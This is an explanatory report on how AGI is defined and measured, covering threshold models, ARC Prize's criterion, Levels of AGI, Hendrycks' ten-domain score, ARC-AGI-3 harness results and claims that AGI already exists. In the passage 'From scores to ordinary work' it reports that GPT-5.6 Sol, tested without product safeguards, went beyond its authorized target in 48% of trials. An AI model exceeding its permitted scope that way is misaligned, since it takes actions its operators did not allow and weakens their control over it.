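*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, with mixed results. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under three other families. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally means little.

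Gallie's idea is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI must always lie in the future. On that view, people who say that AGI already exists contradict themselves. If the concept is essentially contested, they may understand the term correctly and hold an unpopular opinion.

### Fixed, moving and dated thresholds

A simple formal model helps clarify what would have to be shown for each argument to succeed. Let C(t) be the ability of the best AI system at time t, measured in points on a single scale. Suppose, for illustration, that C was 10 in 1997 and rises by 2 points a year, so C(t) = 10 + 2(t − 1997).

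AI meets a fixed threshold, k, when C(t) reaches k. If C(t) = 10 + 2(t − 1997) and k is 80, this happens in 2032. AGI is in the future until 2032 and exists from then on, but its definition doesn't change.

A moving threshold is C(t) + m, where C(t) is the best system's score at time t and m is a margin greater than zero. The best system can never meet this threshold, because that would require C(t) ≥ C(t) + m, and therefore m ≤ 0. If the margin is 40 and the best system scores 10 in 1997 and 80 in 2032, the threshold rises from 50 to 120. Faster progress makes no difference, because the threshold rises just as fast.

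The threshold might instead depend on the AI of 1997, the year Gubrud coined the term. This dated threshold is C(1997) + m. With a margin of 40, it stays fixed at 10 + 40 = 50, which AI reaches in 2017.

| Year | Best AI, C(t) | Fixed threshold, k = 80 | Moving threshold, C(t) + 40 | Dated threshold, C(1997) + 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 10 | 80, not met | 50, not met | 50, not met |
| 2017 | 50 | 80, not met | 90, not met | 50, met |
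| 2032 | 80 | 80, met | 120, not met | 50, met |
| 2047 | 110 | 80, met | 150, not met | 50, met |

Only the moving threshold means that AGI must always be in the future. It works like the word "tomorrow", which always refers to the day after someone says it. The dated threshold works like "the day after 1 November 1997", which was once in the future but is now in the past. Similarly, biologists in the 2000s gave the name "next-generation sequencing" to what were then new methods of reading DNA, and laboratories still use the name now that the methods are routine.

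A system may also never meet a fixed threshold. If C levelled off at 70, AI would never reach a threshold of 80, but because of engineering or physics rather than the meaning of the term.

The habit Hofstadter described doesn't quite match any column of the table, because people raised the standard after a machine had met it. Suppose they start with a standard of 50 and add 40 points each time AI reaches it. AI then meets the standards of 50 in 2017, 90 in 2037 and 130 in 2057. Each time, AGI exists by the current standard until people raise it. To keep AGI permanently in the future, they would have to raise the standard every time before AI met it, and a sudden leap in ability could still take AI past it.

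Real systems have many abilities that don't fit on one scale. If a definition sets a threshold for each ability and requires a system to meet them all, one moving threshold is enough to make the definition impossible to satisfy. The earlier example of skilled workers with the best available software has this effect if that software includes the system being tested, in which case m is effectively just above zero.

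Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the physicist who coined the term, evidently Gubrud, recently said that AGI was already here. His statement is some evidence that he did not intend the term to mean something beyond whatever AI exists at the time, though he has no special authority over whether today's systems qualify.

### ARC Prize's criterion

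The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its tests as AI masters them, which looks at first like a moving threshold. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it designs its benchmarks "to evolve in tandem with frontier AI".

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC test in 2019, stated the criterion behind the ARC tests in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model had done well on the first one. He wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that people will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave a similar account in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. He called it an "observational definition" and said that AGI does not exist as long as anyone can still find such problems.

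On Chollet's criterion, a system is AGI if there is no task that ordinary people find easy but the system usually fails. What ordinary people find easy doesn't change when AI improves, so the threshold is fixed. The tests change because each covers only some of the tasks people find easy, and once a system has mastered a test, that test can't reveal other tasks that the system fails.

An existing system could already satisfy Chollet's criterion, but researchers could confirm this only by repeatedly trying and failing to find a gap. Similarly, a book may be free of misprints before its final proofreading, but no single reading can prove it. The proofreader can only become more confident by rereading the book and finding none.

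A calculation with invented numbers shows how such confidence might grow. Suppose researchers initially think a system is equally likely to have gaps or to have none, and that each year of serious searching has a 50% chance of finding a gap if there is one, independently of other years. After one year without finding a gap, the probability that there are none is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%. After five such years it is about 97%, though it never reaches 100%. If the searches were less thorough and had only a 10% chance each year of finding an existing gap, five years without success would raise the probability from 50% to only about 63%.

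"Impossible" could mean that there are no gaps or that nobody can think of one. On the second reading, a system would become AGI when the test designers ran out of ideas, and might stop being AGI when someone had a better idea. It seems more sensible to count a system as AGI if it has no gaps, and to treat failed searches for gaps as evidence that it has none.

ARC Prize also defines AGI more directly, as a system's ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a fixed threshold too, but a system might meet one standard without the other. ARC Prize warns that if a system has extensive task knowledge that people lack, its score reflects its developers' cleverness in supplying that knowledge. With enough advance preparation, a system might therefore have no gaps but still learn new skills much less efficiently than people do.

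"Easy for ordinary people" also needs a definition. Chollet predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on the second ARC test, ARC-AGI-2, without training. When the foundation tested 400 people, the average score was 66%, Kamradt told Scientific American, though five to ten people would have all the correct answers between them. Many of these puzzles were not easy if "easy" means that nearly everyone can solve them. If it means only that someone in a small group can, the standard for a system is higher, because it has to match the best member of the group on every puzzle.

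Either choice gives a fixed threshold if the foundation keeps to it. The threshold would move if the designers broadened what counts as "easy" whenever AI caught up. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which ordinary people do not find easy. Such tests could be useful, and the designers may find simple versions. But if only experts could pass them, failing them would not count against a system being AGI by Chollet's criterion.

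### Revision and retreat

People change their standards for machine intelligence, sometimes for good reason. Anyone who plays chess well can do many other things too, so chess once seemed a good sign of general ability. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do almost nothing else. Kamradt pointed out to Scientific American that programs that win at chess or Go cannot learn English. Giving up chess as a test was justified because people still wanted to detect the same ability but had learned that chess was a poor way to detect it in machines.

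Retreat differs in that the standard rises only because a machine met it. Suppose a critic says that AI will be general when it can pass the professional exams in medicine, law and engineering, and a system then passes them. If the system turns out to give hopeless advice to real patients and clients, the exams were a poor test and it is reasonable to replace them. The critic is retreating if they now demand original research as well but can't point to anything the exams failed to detect.

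A person's statements before a machine passed the test are good evidence of which has happened. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could hold a conversation without understanding anything, so a follower of his could dismiss GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test without changing position. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. It therefore did not change its position when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI after the model scored nearly perfectly with one of the two harnesses.

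The new standard should also make sense when applied to people. Scientific American remarks, with some irony, that after Deep Blue a machine had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market. Hardly anyone can do all of that. A critic who adopts such a standard is now comparing machines with the best experts in several fields rather than with ordinary people. The standard might be reasonable for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field), but it is not a better measure of the ability ordinary people have.

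Justified revisions don't always make AGI harder to reach. Later authors removed a condition when they dropped Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the brain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do partly because researchers know little about the inner workings of many systems. Morris and colleagues allow that later definitions might include internal processes if research makes these measurable. Better measurement would justify that change whether or not any machine had met the old standard.

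Complaints about moved goalposts often treat different people's standards as if one person held them. If one researcher said in 1990 that chess was the test of intelligence, and another says in 2026 that a machine must keep learning from experience, neither has changed their standard. The San Diego scholars' charge that sceptics retreat from one hypothesis to the next would therefore be strongest against an individual sceptic who had accepted the earlier standard.

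A bet can prevent this sort of confusion. In 1968 McCarthy accepted a bet from the chess player David Levy, who said that no computer would beat him within ten years. Meyer writes that McCarthy was wrong only about how long it would take. Under the bet, McCarthy could not win by lowering the standard, nor could Levy have avoided losing by deciding afterwards that chess didn't matter.

### Words that kept their meaning

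Other terms have kept their meaning after people found or built the things they named. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and described it as hypothetical for decades. In July 2012, researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a new particle that resembled it, and after several more months of studying its properties, they were confident that it was a Higgs boson. It had been one even while they were unsure, and they could now stop calling the Higgs boson hypothetical without changing what the term meant.

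AGI has no description as exact as the one those physicists had. Powered flight is a closer comparison, because people built it and its boundaries were rather vague. The Wright brothers' first flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted about twelve seconds. The usual histories accept it as the first controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine, though people could have decided that such a short hop wasn't really flying. It still counts as flight even though aircraft became far better over the following decades.

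Many Brazilians credit the first flight to Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in Paris in 1906, rather than to the Wrights. One reason is that his aircraft took off on its own wheels, whereas the Wrights' machine started from a rail. The two sides disagree about what a first flight requires, but both place it in the past.

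## What tests say about present systems

If a definition of AGI is detailed enough, someone can score an existing system against it. The system may well fail, but that failure would be a finding about the system, and a better system might pass.

### Percentiles and levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The performance scale has five levels above "no AI":

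| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Someone at the 90th percentile of a group does better than about 90% of it. "Skilled" here means having the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This matters a good deal for rare skills such as translating Finnish. Most adults can't do it at all, so a program could do better than nearly all of them while still translating worse than half the people who know the language.

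Narrow systems also get a level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman because it does that one task better than the world's top scientists. The image generator DALL-E 2 counts as expert because it draws better than most people, but its errors in drawing hands and lettering keep it below the virtuoso level.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues thought that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were competent at some things, such as short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed each one as an "emerging AGI". To count as competent AGI, a chatbot had to reach the level of the median skilled adult on a much broader set of tasks.

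These ratings were judgements, since Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark. They leave open which tasks to include, what proportion a system has to master, and whether some are compulsory, such as tasks that depend on knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent despite being uneven in ability. The proportion chosen could easily change a system's rating. A system that reached the competent level on 85 out of 100 tasks would be competent AGI under an 80% rule but emerging AGI under a 90% rule.

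"Levels of AGI" argues that testers would have to keep adding tasks to a benchmark, since no list could cover everything a general system might do. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes most of the benchmark, including the added tasks, the paper would treat it as having reached that level for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would probably be too unusual to matter.

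Three years later, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the competent level as its definition of AGI. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This assessment is again an overall judgement rather than a test result. If it is right, the first AGI will be far better than people at many things when it qualifies, because its weakest areas will have kept it from qualifying sooner.

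### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and specified the tasks. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. Most modern intelligence tests are based on this theory. The tasks cover ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that solves every task scores 100%, which signifies AGI.

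| Domain | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
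| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. The memory storage tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and describing the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Neither model earned any of the 10 points for memory storage. One retrieval task is to name the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Both models scored zero out of 4 on avoiding made-up answers to questions like this.

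GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 against the same threshold, and 13 of those points came from reasoning and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI improves, and they try to stop this with their list of tasks. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and much stronger models have appeared, so its score of 57% does not measure the level of AI in late 2026.

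The paper also discusses how developers work around models' lack of lasting memory. Because a model can take in a very large amount of text at once, users can give it the whole history of a project each time they need help. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation, breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks, and makes a system look more general than it is.

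One could reply that people use notebooks, and that an employer cares whether the job gets done. But if a system looks up the address in notes it saved that morning, the task doesn't fully settle whether it has remembered the address, and a grader still has to decide. *Defining AI Agents* describes Morris and colleagues as caring about what a system can accomplish, not how, which suggests they would accept the notes.

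The definition in words also sets a lower standard than a score of 100%. It requires an AGI only to match a well-educated adult, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, rather than a person with a college degree. A deaf historian would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and many professors would lose some for calculus. One would want to know how many well-educated adults score 95% before concluding that a machine with that score falls short of them.

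Graders can mark the tasks by hand, and their totals may differ. The paper weights all ten domains equally, which rewards breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score about 51% instead of 57%. Under the original weights, a system could reach 90% with no memory storage, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total.

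### Comparing systems with a sample of people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover all of human cognition. Two of its authors, Morris and Legg, also worked on the levels framework.

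Their list also has ten items, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers can't train on them. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions and calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

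The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education. This comparison group differs from the skilled adults of 2023 and is often easier to beat.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with invented systems, so they don't assess any real one. They say that existing benchmarks are not good enough to apply it, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are building new ones with academic researchers. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of what people can do. But they say that a system that lags behind people on any of the ten clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

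### One profile under several rules

A system's overall result can depend heavily on the rule for combining its scores, as the invented example below shows. The system has a jagged profile, meaning its abilities are very uneven. Each number is the percentage of a sample of adults that it beats in one of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues, and 50 counts as human level.

| Domain | Percentage of adults beaten |
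|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99 |
| Reading and writing | 95 |
| Mathematics | 98 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 85 |
| Working memory | 70 |
| Long-term memory storage | 5 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 60 |
| Visual processing | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 55 |
| Speed | 93 |

The ten scores total 700, for an average of 70. The lowest, for memory storage, is 5, far below human level, but eight of the ten domains are at human level. The system therefore counts as AGI if the definition requires human level in eight domains or an average of at least 50, which it exceeds by 20 points. It doesn't count if the definition requires human level in nine domains or in all ten.

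There are intermediate rules as well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of "aggregation exponents", which control how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. In the standard formula for such a mean, one raises each of the ten scores to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((x<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + x<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

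The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1. As p falls, weak domains get more weight. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest domain score when p is a very large negative number.

| Rule | Result | At least 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 70 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 57 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 31 | No |
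| Minimum (p → −∞) | 5 | No |

GPT-5 fares worse, because its score for memory storage was zero. Its ordinary average is the familiar 57%, but its geometric mean is 0.

The case for a low exponent comes from human psychology. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* observes that an extreme deficiency in one mental ability typically impairs a person badly, and proposes treating machines the same way. That seems right for judging whether a system could hold down a job, but it is less convincing as an account of general intelligence, since a person with severe amnesia may be unable to work and still be plainly intelligent.

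Requiring human level in every domain is also a strict rule, which most people would fail. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would be above the median in all of them. If they were perfectly correlated, half of all people would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but far from perfectly, so the true share lies between these figures. The ordinary average is too lenient, because a system could pass with almost no ability in several domains.

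### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark that is meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills in unfamiliar environments. A program might reach the goal by trying everything, so the foundation counts actions. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous year, the foundation hoped that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. It also set out to build hundreds of new environments. Earlier ARC puzzles had become less informative as developers began using training data that targeted them directly.

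At first the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, mentioned earlier, followed in September 2026. The higher one came from a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

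With the standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already drawn attention to these features. It reports that the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

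TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same.

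TNW's headline is a little overstated, though. When both used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the model had also improved a great deal. Tripling Sol's score would give only about 23%.

There are objections to both harnesses. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they worked out a minute ago, so discarding the model's reasoning looks like an artificial handicap. But a harness that suits one company's models is a poor way to rank them against other companies' models. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

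ARC Prize found that Astra was more efficient than the median tested person on 96% of levels, meaning it used fewer actions. It turned each environment into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model the best the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change".

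ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, and the benchmark samples only one kind of ability. It doesn't test whether a system can follow a conversation, remember a colleague's preferences for a month or avoid inventing facts. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract reasoning that the ARC challenge measures under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points out of 100 in their scheme.

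If someone had defined AGI as a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3 with any harness, AGI would have changed from a future system to an existing one between March and September 2026.

A high score can also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to tell systems apart. Developers may also train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune their systems to do well on the test. The RAND researchers would rather fund a steady supply of new tests with private questions than look for a definitive test.

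### The same system under many definitions

Prompted by the claims by Huang and Brockman, AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, collected the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. At the start of its review of 10 September 2026, the society acknowledges that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." It presents Astra's results alongside the proposed tests.

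The list includes Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, an employment test named after the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, and measures from robotics, video games and self-driving cars. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a set of ten very different tasks, and they would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this proposal in his reply to Huang.

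Some of these tests have no direct result for Astra. In the rows for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by originating something its designers can't explain, the review uses evidence from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for an ability that a newer model has presumably kept, but it is only indirect evidence about Astra.

Astra's published results cover reasoning, computer use, programming, science and professional work. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves command-line work. These tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that Astra is much better at mathematics than at using a computer. Without human scores on the same tests, they can't be combined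 into a profile like the one above.

The review also distinguishes what each system did. Within days of the two men's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped formalize and check it. AGI Society notes that abilities spread over several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Someone who wants to count them together has to argue that the "system" is everything OpenAI runs.

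*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* works in the other direction. As mentioned earlier, it judges one claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, by several families of definition. The families differ in what they count as an achievement:

| Family of definition | What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
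| Performance | Doing tasks | Certified |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability ontology | A place on a scale of abilities | Not certified |
| Psychometric | A profile on tests of mental ability | Not certified |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | Not certified |
| Deflationary | Nothing; rejects a yes-or-no answer | None |

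According to the paper, the claim is appealing partly because it combines two standards without saying so. The phrase "well-educated adult" recalls the demanding definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, who test all ten domains. "Many cognitive tasks" is a much more permissive standard, which a system can meet while failing several domains. Someone who hears the claim may think the system has passed the harder test.

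Some of the evidence behind these verdicts is dated. For skill acquisition, the paper cites the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition, which solved 24% of the private puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are far better, and an assessor might now find it harder to reach a verdict on that row. The psychometric verdict would also need new scores. It would be worthwhile for independent scorers to repeat the exercise, as the author requests.

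Better evidence could therefore change a verdict under a given definition, but it can't show which definition to use. The paper says of the best-known measures that "They are three quantities", meaning that Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet are measuring different things, not offering rival estimates of one. Similarly, measuring a person's height, weight and age more accurately won't show which of them is really "size". The choice has to depend on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to retrain a workforce might care most about the economic definition, while a researcher studying how machines learn might prefer skill acquisition. The paper suggests that whoever adopts a definition should also ask who wrote it and who gains from its verdict. A company's interest in the answer doesn't make its definition wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else certify whether a system meets it.

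### From scores to ordinary work

The designers of these tests are cautious about inferring from good scores that a system can do a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues insist that tests of mental faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work. Morris and colleagues give an early example of how a system's performance in practice can fall short of its ability. They rated DALL-E 2 at the expert level but thought it might perform only at the competent level in practice, because most people found it hard to write instructions that produced its best pictures.

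Ability scores also do not measure what a system tends to do. OpenAI reports that it tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A business might refuse to employ a very able system that behaved as Sol did.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, offers informal evidence from longer tasks. In November 2026, his newsletter One Useful Thing described his trials of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which he had used before its public launch. To count as AGI by his standard, a system must match most human experts across most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This standard excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, but it is more demanding in comparing systems with experts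 rather than with a well-educated adult. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

In one request, he asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

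Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about public works projects before they went out to bid. It read agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it, and Fable estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because some of the infrastructure it needed wasn't in place. The trial shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one. Mollick thinks that if AGI means doing so consistently and independently, we are probably not there yet.

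Fable fell short mostly in taste and judgement. Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 as something people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked for comments on the poems' rhythm and wording, it wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but found none of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was Fable's weakness and how much was his own failure to say what he wanted.

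These trials are limited as evidence because one person chose the tasks and judged the results, with no fixed scoring rule and no group of experts doing the same work for comparison. But nobody had told Fable exactly what a good result would look like, so the trials also tested whether it could judge its own work, such as whether a website it had made was boring. Benchmarks tend to miss this ability, and a system can answer nearly every question in an exam and still lack it.

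In another trial, Mollick told Fable to find and answer an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also failed to register its methods in advance, as he had asked it to do. Another AI model, acting as reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing. Mollick spent less than an hour on the project, and no human, including him, has fully checked the results.

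## Arguments that AGI already exists, and the replies

Mollick said only "almost", but others have said outright that AGI is here. The first widely read claims appeared in 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

### The claims of 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a report on their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They took their account of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by a group of psychologists, which mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They defined AGI as a system with these abilities at or above human level. They tried to invent tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-4's training data. In the best-known task, they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable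 drawing. They concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

Bubeck and colleagues, who called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI, acknowledged that it planned badly and could not keep learning from experience after its training. It therefore fell short of their own definition. Outsiders also had trouble checking the results, because they had no access to that version of the model and OpenAI had not disclosed its training data.

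Seven months later, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim with much less hedging in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They admitted that the leading models had many flaws, but compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones far surpassed it. They judged the models mainly by breadth. They wrote that the best language models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be put in ordinary language and the result can be measured.

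Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, wrote a reply with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus accuses the two men of changing the definition of AGI to fit whatever AI systems do now. As counterexamples, he says the models could not reliably write somebody's biography without making things up, or play chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves.

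The accusation is somewhat inconsistent with the counterexamples. If AGI meant whatever AI does now, AGI would always exist, and an illegal chess move could not be evidence against its existence. The counterexamples are relevant only because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a standard that a model could fail. Inventing facts in a biography does seem to fail it, but playing like a grandmaster requires much more than competence.

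Marcus's definition, from May 2023, requires a system to be flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as people. He says that Goertzel and Legg, whom he had consulted, both approved it. The main difference from the *Noema* essay is reliability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated frequent mistakes as early problems in a system that is already AGI, whereas Marcus thinks a system that makes them isn't AGI yet. His threshold is fixed, though imprecise, and he writes that he will be satisfied "if and when" a system reaches it.

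### The argument in *Nature*

The most developed argument that AGI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment that *Nature* published in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), the San Diego scholars mentioned earlier, are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and they say the evidence that it does is clear. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the university's account, Johnson explains that they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each).

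Much depends on whether "a human" means one person or humans collectively. No individual can do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans collectively can, which include translating Finnish, proving theorems and diagnosing rare diseases. The lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, told Johnson that an AGI need not know everything or solve every problem, because no individual person can. He concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

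From the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, and from Johnson's account, one can set out the argument roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We conclude this about other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. The best language models now say and do things that would be more than enough to convince us in the case of a person.
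4. It would be biased to demand more of a machine than of a person.
5. So the best language models have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a child with a rash, a fever and white spots inside the cheeks diagnoses measles because it would explain all three better than anything else would. Chen and colleagues likewise treat no single test as decisive. They say evidence accumulates, and they sort it into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent reasoning about creative and practical matters. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is unnecessary, since we don't withhold general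 intelligence from people who have never revolutionised a science.

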